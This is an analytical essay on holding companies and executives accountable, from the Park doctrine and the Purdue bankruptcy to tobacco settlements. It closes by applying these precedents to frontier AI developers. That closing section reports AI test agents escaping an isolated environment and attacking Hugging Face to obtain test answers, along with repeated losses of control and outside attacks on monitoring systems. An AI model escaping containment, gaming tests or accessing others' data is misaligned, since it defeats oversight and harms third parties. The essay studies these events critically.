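The doctrine began with Joseph Dotterweich, who managed a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress had put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He reasoned that customers cannot inspect a drug themselves, while the people who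 ship it can at least try to find out what is wrong with it.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about the second infestation. He asked his staff, who told him the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. Park argued that he had to rely on his subordinates, but the Philadelphia infestation had already given him reason to doubt that relying on them was working. The jury convicted him, and he paid a fine of $250.

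After *Park*, the government has to prove that:

- the company broke the law;
- the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it;
- the defendant failed to do so.

An executive can defend himself by offering evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, which the government must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. The Court said the law requires the highest standard of foresight and vigilance, but not the impossible. Judges have applied this defence strictly. In 1976 an appeals court rejected a Hawaiian food company's argument that it could not keep birds out of its rice until the materials for a huge wire cage arrived, because the company could have thought of the cage sooner.

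The doctrine applies to few crimes. Prosecutors use it mainly against misdemeanours under the food and drug law, which carry at most one year in prison for a first offence. Congress also mentioned responsible corporate officers in the main clean air and clean water laws, but most crimes under those laws still require knowledge or negligence. The doctrine would not have reached the people who sold the Pinto or leaded gasoline, and the Food and Drug Administration had no general power over cigarettes until 2009.

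### The three Purdue executives

In 2007, when Purdue's affiliate admitted to fraudulent marketing, three executives pleaded guilty under the food and drug law to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible corporate officers. They were Michael Friedman, the president, Howard Udell, the chief lawyer, and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief medical officer. They accepted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the misbranding, but did not admit knowing about it.

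The three executives paid a total of $34.5 million, and each received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. Judge Jones did not send them to prison, because the prosecution had offered no proof that they knew about the wrongdoing. The prosecutors in Virginia had wanted to bring felony charges, according to a 2006 memo that *The New York Times* reported on in 2018, but senior Justice Department officials did not support the charges. The pleas therefore do not establish whether the three men were careless or had taken part in the fraud.

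The health department then barred them from federal health programmes for 20 years, later reduced to 12. This would have made it very hard for them to work for any drug company. They appealed, arguing that an offence that required no proof of knowledge could not be a misdemeanour "relating to" fraud, as the exclusion law required. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit disagreed, two to one, because the offence they admitted to arose from their company's fraud. But the court held that the department had not properly explained why it chose 12 years when its earlier cases suggested a much shorter period, and sent that question back.

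The exclusion was probably a worse punishment than probation, and it shows that a conviction can end an executive's career even without proof that they knew of the wrongdoing. But it did little to reform Purdue, which later committed the crimes behind its second guilty plea.

### Prosecutions that required more

Prosecutors elsewhere have won convictions that did depend on an executive's own state of mind.

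| Defendant | Main conviction | What the prosecution had to prove | Sentence | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart Parnell, Peanut Corporation of America | Conspiracy, fraud and shipping contaminated food | Intent to defraud or mislead | 28 years (2015) | Lost his appeal in 2018 |
| Don Blankenship, Massey Energy | Conspiracy to violate mine safety rules | Willfulness, which could include reckless disregard | 1 year and a $250,000 fine (2016) | Left prison in 2017; later attempts to overturn the conviction failed |
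| John Kapoor, Insys Therapeutics | Racketeering conspiracy | An agreement to bribe doctors and defraud insurers | 5½ years (2020) | Lost his appeal in 2021 |
| Stephan Schmidheiny, Eternit | Manslaughter of 392 people | Negligence that caused each death, aggravated by awareness of the danger | 12 years (2023) | An appeal court cut this to 9½ years, for 91 deaths, in April 2025 |

Parnell's peanut products spread salmonella that made more than 700 people ill and was linked to nine deaths. His company had sent customers false certificates saying the products had tested clean. When he heard that results were late, he emailed an employee to "just ship it". Parnell ran a fairly small business and dealt with such details himself, so prosecutors didn't have to trace knowledge of the problem up to him through layers of management.

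Blankenship was the chief executive of a far larger company. In 2010 an explosion at one of its West Virginia coal mines killed 29 men. He received constant reports on production and safety violations, and he recorded many of his own phone calls. In one, he said an internal memo criticizing the company's safety practices would be a "terrible document to be in discovery" if there were a fatal accident. The jury convicted him of the conspiracy but acquitted him of felony charges of lying to investors and regulators. He was sentenced to a year in prison, the maximum for conspiring to break mine safety rules, even willfully. Parnell's sentence was 28 times as long, partly because the sentencing rules for fraud take account of customers' financial losses.

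Kapoor founded Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray for cancer pain. The company paid doctors to prescribe it, disguising the bribes as fees for educational talks, and misled insurers about patients' diagnoses. Two of Kapoor's senior executives pleaded guilty and testified against him. Prosecutors often need such witnesses when an executive gives instructions in person.

Schmidheiny was 28 when he took over his family's asbestos business in 1976. That year he gathered his managers in Germany to discuss the dangers of asbestos, and prosecutors later used the meeting as evidence that he understood them. His lawyers say he spent heavily on making the factories safer. An appeal court sentenced him to 18 years in 2013 for causing an environmental disaster, but Italy's highest court threw out the case the next year, ruling that the time limit had started when the Italian factories closed in 1986.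 Prosecutors then charged him over individual deaths, because the time limit for those starts when each person dies. By the 2025 appeal, when he was 77, the time limit had also passed for some of the deaths.

### The case for holding individuals liable

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Suppose a chief executive owns 0.1% of her company and will earn a $5 million bonus from a dangerous product. There is a one-in-five chance that the government will find out and fine the company $2 billion. The company's expected loss is $400 million, but her share of it is

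0.2 × 0.001 × $2,000 million = $0.4 million.

A harmful product can be a terrible bet for the company but an excellent one for the executive who earns a bonus from it. The board could take back the bonus, but she may have retired and spent it before anyone discovers the harm. Companies and their insurers can sometimes cover her legal costs and settlements, but nobody else can serve her prison sentence.

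Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so a likely short prison sentence probably deters executives more than an unlikely long one. On that view, a dozen one-year sentences across the food industry would do more for safety than one 28-year sentence for a peanut company executive.

Critics worry that prosecutors will punish whoever is easiest to convict. Mary Wilkerson, a quality manager at Parnell's company, went to prison for five years for obstructing the investigation, and a company under pressure has a strong incentive to blame someone like her. Punishing individuals can also satisfy the public while the company keeps the same bonuses and targets. These dangers are real, and they are reasons to pursue the company as well and to start with whoever had the authority to stop the harm. A responsible officer rule directs prosecutors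 towards senior managers, since a junior employee can usually show that she had no power to halt a shipment.

Punishing people who did nothing wrong is harder to defend. Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg company, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. They had not known the eggs were contaminated, but each received three months in jail. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, and two of the three judges pointed to evidence that the DeCosters had been negligent. Negligence seems the right minimum for prison, and longer sentences should require recklessness or worse. A modest fine or a temporary ban from the industry is easier to justify without fault, because an executive who accepts a well-paid job running a dangerous business also accepts responsibility for its safety.

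Personal liability could also encourage executives to avoid learning about dangers. This is a strong objection to rules that punish only those who knew, since they reward an executive who tells her staff to keep bad news from her. It has little force against the rule in *Park*, under which ignorance is no defence and finding out early is the best way to avoid a violation. An executive might respond by arranging to have no clear authority over safety. Since 2016, Britain has tried to prevent this in banking by requiring each bank to assign its main responsibilities to named senior managers. Regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area, so her best protection is a record of the warnings she received and what she did about them.

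### The suits against Sam Altman

Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* (2026) argues that AI leaders who endanger others for profit should face severe consequences if they fail. Two states have sued Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both suits are civil, so he cannot be sentenced to prison in either.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten claims, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. All are against both OpenAI and Altman except fraudulent misrepresentation, which is against OpenAI alone.

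Florida alleges that Altman took part in the wrongdoing himself, and does not rely on the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Corporate officers are generally liable for their own wrongs. According to the complaint, Altman personally decided which ChatGPT features went into production. Most specifically, Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that he wrongly told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of an earlier model, GPT-4.

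The state links GPT-4o to several deaths, including the suicide of a 16-year-old after long conversations with ChatGPT. To win damages for such harms, the state would have to show that the conduct it alleges caused them. That may mean showing that longer testing would have found the problem and led OpenAI to fix it.

These are allegations, and much of the account of Altman's conduct comes from press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article of April 2026. The complaint also quotes his 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", which is poor evidence of what he knew in 2024 about a chatbot's effect on teenagers. If he overruled his safety staff, their warnings would be much better evidence, and discovery could show what they told him. Florida may not need to prove actual knowledge for every claim. Under its trade practices law, a violation is "willful" if the defendant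 knew *or should have known* that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, and each willful violation can cost up to $10,000.

OpenAI did not immediately comment when Florida sued the company and its CEO, Sam Altman, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). The case went to federal court, but in September the judge sent it back to state court because she lacked jurisdiction over the state's claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September, the state asked for an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Florida had also widened an earlier investigation of the company to consider criminal charges, according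 to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its deceptive trade practices law and a law protecting children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing, and wants Altman held personally liable for the deception. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and an order requiring a court-appointed expert to approve new models. OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that it wants rules for "the entire AI industry - not just one company".

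The second suit supports the first less than it might seem to, because whole passages of the two are nearly identical and the same outside lawyer, Ashley Keller, represents both states. Klibanoff (2026) also points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that the Texas attorney general was running for the US Senate with heavy backing from Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company. His motives don't make the allegations false, but they are a reason to wait for the evidence. Neither state's claims against Altman have reached trial.

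## How bankruptcy and mass settlements limit accountability

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only to the extent that it would have to pay. Some companies can do more harm than they could pay for. Others have used bankruptcy law to settle thousands of suits at once, sometimes when they were far from insolvent. Victims usually get some money, but often much less than their claims are worth, and the people who owned or ran the company may never face a trial.

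### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

But the firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but the firm would reject it because it would save the firm only $100 million. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $50 billion in assets.

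A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, so the harm beyond its means does not deter it. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such firms take too little care and enter dangerous businesses too readily. His example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

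The problem is smaller if the firm is liable only when it was careless. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $80 million and cuts the risk of an accident from 1% to 0.4%. If the firm must pay for any accident, the safeguard lowers its expected liability by only $60 million, so the firm won't buy it. If the firm is liable only for failing to take this precaution, buying the safeguard eliminates its $100 million expected liability, so the firm will buy it. Under either rule, the firm would not buy a safeguard that cost $500 million.

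The firm also has little reason to insure itself. Full coverage would cost at least $1 billion, and nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. The state can make insurance compulsory, but a fully insured firm may become less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions it takes. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets would shut out small firms that could have paid for the harm they were likely to do. Shavell also considers safety regulation, prison and letting victims sue a firm's owners. Suing the owners matters most when the company has already paid its money out to them, as Purdue had.

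### How bankruptcy handles mass claims

A US company that files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business reorganise its debts, goes through roughly these steps:

1. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company.
2. Everyone with a claim files it with one court by a deadline, and the company's assets form a common pool called the estate.
3. The company and its creditors negotiate a plan for dividing the pool, and the creditors vote on it in groups.
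4. If the judge approves the plan, it binds everyone, including those who voted against it, and the company's old debts are replaced by whatever the plan promises.

Pooling claims in bankruptcy prevents a race to court. If a company has $100 million and owes 1,000 victims $1 million each, the first 100 to win their cases could take everything. In bankruptcy, each of the 1,000 would get $100,000, before legal costs.

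Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, when it faced about 16,500 asbestos suits. It could still pay its bills, but it expected tens of thousands more claims. Its plan took effect in 1988 and created a trust that received much of the company's stock. Present and future asbestos claims went to the trust instead of the company. Johns-Manville went back to selling insulation and has belonged to Berkshire Hathaway since 2001.

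Future claims were difficult to handle because a man who breathed asbestos in 1975 might not fall ill until 2010, so he had no reason to vote on a plan in 1986. In 1994 Congress wrote a version of the Manville arrangement into the Bankruptcy Code as section 524(g). The court must appoint someone to represent future victims, at least 75% of the current claimants who vote must approve the plan, and the trust must be able to treat present and future claims in much the same way. In return, the court can protect some parties who are not bankrupt, such as the company's insurers and owners, from related lawsuits.

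The Manville trust began by paying claims in full and nearly ran out of cash within two years. From 1995 it paid 10% of a claim's value, and more recently 5.1%. It values a standard mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so at 5.1% the victim gets $17,850. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed asbestos trusts in 2011, the median trust was paying 25% and the lowest 1.1%. Many victims can collect from several trusts, because they worked with several companies' products. But the trusts generally pay no punitive damages, and they do not investigate what any executive knew.

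### The Texas two-step

Texas law lets a company split itself in two and choose which half takes which assets and debts. In the Texas two-step, a solvent company puts its liabilities into a new company with little business of its own, and only the new company files for bankruptcy. The parent asks the court to halt the lawsuits against it too, while it keeps doing business and paying dividends.

Johnson & Johnson tried to use bankruptcy to resolve suits from tens of thousands of people who blamed its talcum powder for their cancers, a link the company denies. In October 2021 it put the claims into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. To answer the charge that LTL would have no money for victims, Johnson & Johnson backed it with a funding promise worth about $61.5 billion. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy case dismissed because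 a company with that much money behind it was not in financial distress.

LTL filed again in April, about two hours after the first case formally ended, with a weaker funding promise and an offer of $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed that case in July. A third attempt, through a subsidiary called Red River Talc, failed in March 2025, when a Texas judge found serious flaws in the vote and rejected the plan's releases. Johnson & Johnson then said it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts.

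These rulings make the two-step hard to use but don't rule it out. Georgia-Pacific put its asbestos liabilities into a company called Bestwall in 2017, and the courts let Bestwall's bankruptcy continue. Eight years later, the victims were still waiting for an approved plan.

### The Sacklers' release and the Supreme Court

Purdue, unlike Johnson & Johnson, could not have paid what claimants were asking for. It faced more than 2,600 suits when it filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and the claims against it came to more than $40 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* (2025). That total is more than the US economy produces in a year, so it is not a reliable measure of the harm Purdue did.

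A bankruptcy judge approved Purdue's first plan in 2021. The plan included a third-party release, a provision that ends claims against people who are not bankrupt. Opioid victims would have lost their civil claims against the Sacklers whether or not they agreed. In return, the family offered $4.325 billion, as Purdue Pharma (2021) announced, and later up to $6 billion.

The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, challenged the plan, and the Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* in June 2024. The plan's supporters relied on a line in the Bankruptcy Code that lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision". Justice Gorsuch answered that this line ends a list of powers over the bankrupt company's own affairs, so it does not cover other people's debts. Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*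 (2024) gives two further reasons from his opinion. Congress had expressly allowed such releases in asbestos cases, which suggests that it had not already allowed them everywhere, and a debtor in bankruptcy gives up nearly everything in exchange for a fresh start.

The Sacklers wanted the fresh start that bankruptcy offers without making all their assets available to creditors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* notes that their release was even broader than a bankrupt person could have got, because it covered claims for fraud and wilful injury.

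In his dissent, Justice Kavanaugh called the ruling "devastating for more than 100,000 opioid victims and their families", Howe reports in *Supreme Court blocks OxyContin bankruptcy plan*. Kavanaugh argued that judges had approved such releases for decades, and that without one the victims might recover nothing. Purdue had promised to cover many of the Sacklers' legal costs, so suits against the family could have used up the company's money too. The family was also unlikely to pay billions if it still had to fight every suit.

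Gorsuch has the better reading of the statute, since the asbestos section would be largely unnecessary if the general one already covered it. Kavanaugh's fear was reasonable, but it did not come true. The family then offered up to $7 billion, which Purdue Pharma (2025) put at $1 billion more than before, and victims could refuse to release the family from liability. The financial gain was smaller than it looks, because the new plan started about two years after the ruling. At 4.5% interest, $7 billion in 2026 is worth about $6.4 billion in 2024, before accounting for any difference in the payment schedules.

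### The plan in force since May 2026

Judge Sean Lane approved the new plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. The early payments below are rounded from the California Attorney General's figures. The later payments are combined into a single remainder, assuming the family pays $6.5 billion in total and spreads the rest evenly.

| Date | Payer | Amount | Value in May 2026 at 4.5% |
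|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Purdue | $0.9 billion | $0.90 billion |
| May 2026 | Sacklers | $1.5 billion | $1.50 billion |
| May 2027 | Sacklers | $0.5 billion | $0.48 billion |
| May 2028 | Sacklers | $0.5 billion | $0.46 billion |
| May 2029 | Sacklers | $0.4 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 2030 to 2041 | Sacklers | $3.6 billion | $2.40 billion |
| **Total** | | **$7.4 billion** | **$6.1 billion** |

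The last column divides each payment by 1.045 for every year of waiting. A payment of $300 million due in 2041, for example, is worth

$300 million / 1.045^15 ≈ $155 million.

The 4.5% rate comes from the family's settlement contract, posted by National Opioid Settlement (2026), which uses it to price an early payment by one group of relatives. On these assumptions, the Sacklers' $6.5 billion costs them about $5.2 billion in today's money, or about $4.5 billion if they can earn 8% on their investments.

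The share going to states and local governments loses more of its value because its payments rise again at the end. National Opioid Settlement's *Exhibit M-1* (2026) lists 16 payments to them totaling up to $3.485 billion, which are worth about $2.62 billion when discounted at 4.5%.

Judge Arleo, who sentenced Purdue, asked why the family could take 15 years to pay. Lawyers told her the family had to sell other businesses to raise the cash. "They'd rather pay it from future money than pay it now," she replied, according to Mulvihill. Rough arithmetic supports her. By the family's account, it kept more than $5 billion of Purdue's payments after tax. Invested at 4.5% a year from 2013, the middle of the period when Purdue made the payments, $5 billion would have grown to about $8.9 billion by 2026.

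Individual victims share up to $865 million, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by Purdue's lawyers, Davis Polk. Mulvihill reports expected payments of about $8,000 to $16,000 each, and more than $1 billion in legal and professional fees, which is more than all the individual victims will get together. Some families may get nothing because they can't find prescriptions from twenty years ago. Still, this is the only major opioid settlement that pays individuals.

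A creditor who wants to keep the right to sue the Sacklers can refuse the release and accept a smaller payment from the plan. More than 99% of voting creditors supported the deal. This release rests on real consent, unlike the first plan's, but for most victims the alternative was to pay for a lawsuit against billionaires.

Purdue's business passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by an independent foundation. Knoa still makes opioids, along with overdose and addiction treatments. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025), a court order bars Knoa from marketing its opioids, lobbying or tying pay to opioid sales. Any surplus goes to the foundation and to state and local governments for work on the opioid crisis.

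The plan is also why the federal government collects so little of Purdue's criminal penalty. The $3.544 billion fine became a claim in the bankruptcy. The Department of Justice reduces the $2 billion forfeiture by up to $1.775 billion for what Purdue's bankruptcy gives state, local and tribal governments, which leaves $225 million. The government also had a civil claim of $2.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma’s $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge*, so it is collecting less than 3% of about $8.3 billion. The discount is defensible, because any more would mostly have come from the victims and local governments. But the $8.3 billion total is misleading, because nobody expected Purdue to pay it.

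### Two tobacco settlements

The biggest US cigarette companies settled with 46 states in November 1998 without going bankrupt. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes, in amounts that rise and fall with sales. They also accepted limits on advertising and closed the Tobacco Institute. Smokers got nothing directly, but kept the right to sue. The companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost at once, so smokers paid much of the bill, though the higher prices also led some to quit.

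The deal gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned of bankruptcy, and dozens of states asked the judge to reduce the bond because they stood to lose their settlement payments.

In 2015, a Quebec judge found three cigarette companies at fault and awarded smokers more than C$15 billion in two class actions. An appeal court upheld most of the judgment on 1 March 2019, and all three companies sought protection from their creditors within the month. Those filings froze the Quebec award and every other tobacco suit against them in Canada for six years, while they went on selling cigarettes.

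| | United States, 1998 | Canada, 2025 | Purdue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | About $206 billion over 25 years | C$32.5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| For individual victims | Nothing | About C$6.6 billion | Up to $865 million |
| Claims that ended | The states' | Those against the companies and their foreign parents | Those against Purdue; those against the Sacklers only by consent |
| Finding of fault | None in the settlement; courts found fault in separate cases | Before the settlement, in 2015 | Purdue's guilty pleas; none against the Sacklers |

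Quebec's smokers will get about C$4.1 billion, less than a third of what the companies owed them after the appeal court's ruling. Smokers elsewhere in Canada, who had won nothing in court, will share C$2.5 billion. Most of the rest of the settlement goes to provinces and territories. The companies will make an initial payment of about C$12.5 billion and pay the remainder from future profits, so Canada's governments now also depend on cigarette sales.

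### What a settlement buys

The strongest argument for these deals is compensation. Without them, one victim with a good lawyer might win millions while another with the same illness got nothing, and both might wait ten years. Insolvency can be slow too, as it was in Canada, but the alternative there was a fight over three companies that could not pay everyone. Purdue's settlement will also make more internal documents public than most trials would. Purdue's lawyer, Marshall Huebner, told the court that "no party is buying immunity", and the plan leaves the Sacklers open to criminal charges.

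In the settlement contract, the parties state that they signed to avoid the "delay, expense, inconvenience, and uncertainty of further litigation". For victims, that mainly means getting money sooner. The Sacklers, in return for what they pay, also avoid having to explain old emails to a jury. No judge has decided whether the government's allegations against the family are true, and published documents can't settle that question by themselves, because nobody has to answer for them under cross-examination.

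The tobacco cases show that compensation does not have to rule out a public finding. The 1998 settlement bound the states but not the federal government, which later proved its racketeering case. Quebec's smokers won their judgment before the companies sought protection from creditors. The Sacklers, by contrast, have settled with every eligible state, and settled the federal government's civil claims in 2020. They could now face trial only on a criminal charge or in a suit by someone who turned down the release.

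## Where the precedents apply to frontier AI developers

The Purdue settlement pays for harm that has already happened. Most people who compare AI companies with Purdue or the cigarette makers want to prevent harm, and the comparison helps them do that only if it is sound.

An analogy between two companies is sound if they share the feature that explains why people blamed the first one. Like the cigarette makers, frontier AI developers (the companies building AI models at or near the limit of current capability) are rich and lobby hard, but wealth does not explain the racketeering ruling against the cigarette makers. A poor company that told the same lies would also have committed fraud, and a rich one whose scientists had found nothing wrong with smoking would not have. Any other parallel can be tested by asking whether the company in the old case would still deserve blame without the shared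 feature.

### Who makes the comparison

In November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI companies should be open about the risks, or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. The comparison also suits Anthropic's business, because the company has built its brand on safety and transparency. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of overhyping the risks for commercial reasons, and that he says his concerns are genuine. Whatever his motives, openness alone would not be enough to avoid the failures he describes, because a company also has to act on the dangers it discloses.

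The California report on frontier AI policy uses the precedents to design rules. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from tobacco that companies should disclose what they know about risks, and from the oil industry that outsiders should check companies' claims. They say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies, and neither lesson depends on bad motives. For example, Robert Kehoe may have been sincere about leaded gasoline, but someone else still needed to check his work.

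Their account of Exxon is less careful, because it describes the researchers as 63 to 83% accurate, when that range is the share of their projections that passed a test.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

Asbestos workers could not protect themselves from cancer partly because they did not have the companies' mouse results. Bommasani and colleagues see a similar gap in AI, where developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks.

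In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that took 19 months in the earlier period would then take about nine and a half months, with a range of roughly six to 15. Faster progress gives outsiders less time to notice a danger and respond.

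Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing this as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, since faster rivals could be dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration counted.

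The sponsors of the Saranac experiments were able to have a paragraph on tumours deleted without readers learning that it had existed. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a large improvement because the public at least knows that something is missing, although Anthropic still decides what the public sees.

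METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models at the time posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

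The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so publishing it was very different from denying that smoking causes cancer. But the sentence left out the company's doubts, and only a reader with access to the private version could have noticed the omission.

### When assurances outrun practice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction.) About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

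California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges all three kinds of wrongdoing found in the older cases. It accuses OpenAI of imposing a risk by testing, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous, of deceiving the public by promising strict control and constant oversight, and of obstructing the state's investigation by refusing to give details of other incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

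The state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Which of the two happened matters a great deal. An employee who saw the signs, understood them and let the tests continue was probably reckless. If nobody saw them, OpenAI may have been only negligent. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it, days later. That account helps OpenAI against the charge that it knew about the attack at the time, but it also suggests that OpenAI did not maintain the constant oversight it had promised.

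The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but that is an easy claim to make in hindsight. Anything OpenAI's staff wrote before July about whether the test environment would stay secure would be much better evidence.

OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Leaving out the others may have misled nobody if they were trivial, but it would be hard to defend if they included attacks on outsiders. The state says it cannot tell how serious they were because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

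In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The steps OpenAI took are relevant to what a court should order now. Its objection to being singled out resembles Ford's argument that most small cars would have failed the Pinto's crash test. The objection may show that the state is enforcing the law unevenly, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's promises about its own testing were true.

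California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would hardly trouble OpenAI. A court might instead count each misleading statement, or each person who received one, and reach a far larger sum. The state has also asked for orders to change how OpenAI tests its models and for any profits from the alleged violations, which probably matter more.

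### A developer that does not look

A developer could avoid having to admit to 80 incidents by not monitoring its agents closely enough to notice them. Under the Supreme Court's test, this is willful blindness only if the developer believes that something is very probably wrong and deliberately acts to avoid confirming it. The table applies the test to a developer about to run a new model in an isolated environment that the model will escape.

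| What the developer believes | What it does | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Escape is very unlikely, after proper checks | Monitors the run, but the monitoring fails | An honest failure |
| It has never considered the question | Runs the test without monitoring | Negligence |
| There is a one-in-five chance of escape | Runs the test without monitoring, to save money | Recklessness |
| Escape is almost certain | Turns off the activity logs so that nobody will have to report it | Willful blindness |

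Few developers would believe that a particular run was almost certain to go wrong. A whole research programme is different. If each run has a 3% chance of a loss of control, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one loss in 100 runs is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

A developer that expects this and decides not to record what its agents do has arguably met both parts of the test. A court wary of statistical knowledge might still want proof of what the developer believed about a particular run.

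California alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out protections when it experimented with its models. A developer may do this to find out what a model can do, which is the opposite of willful blindness, but testing without protections makes containment and monitoring more important.

Some developers have also let outsiders look for weaknesses in their monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A developer that invites such attacks is trying to learn its weaknesses, but once it has the results, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about them.

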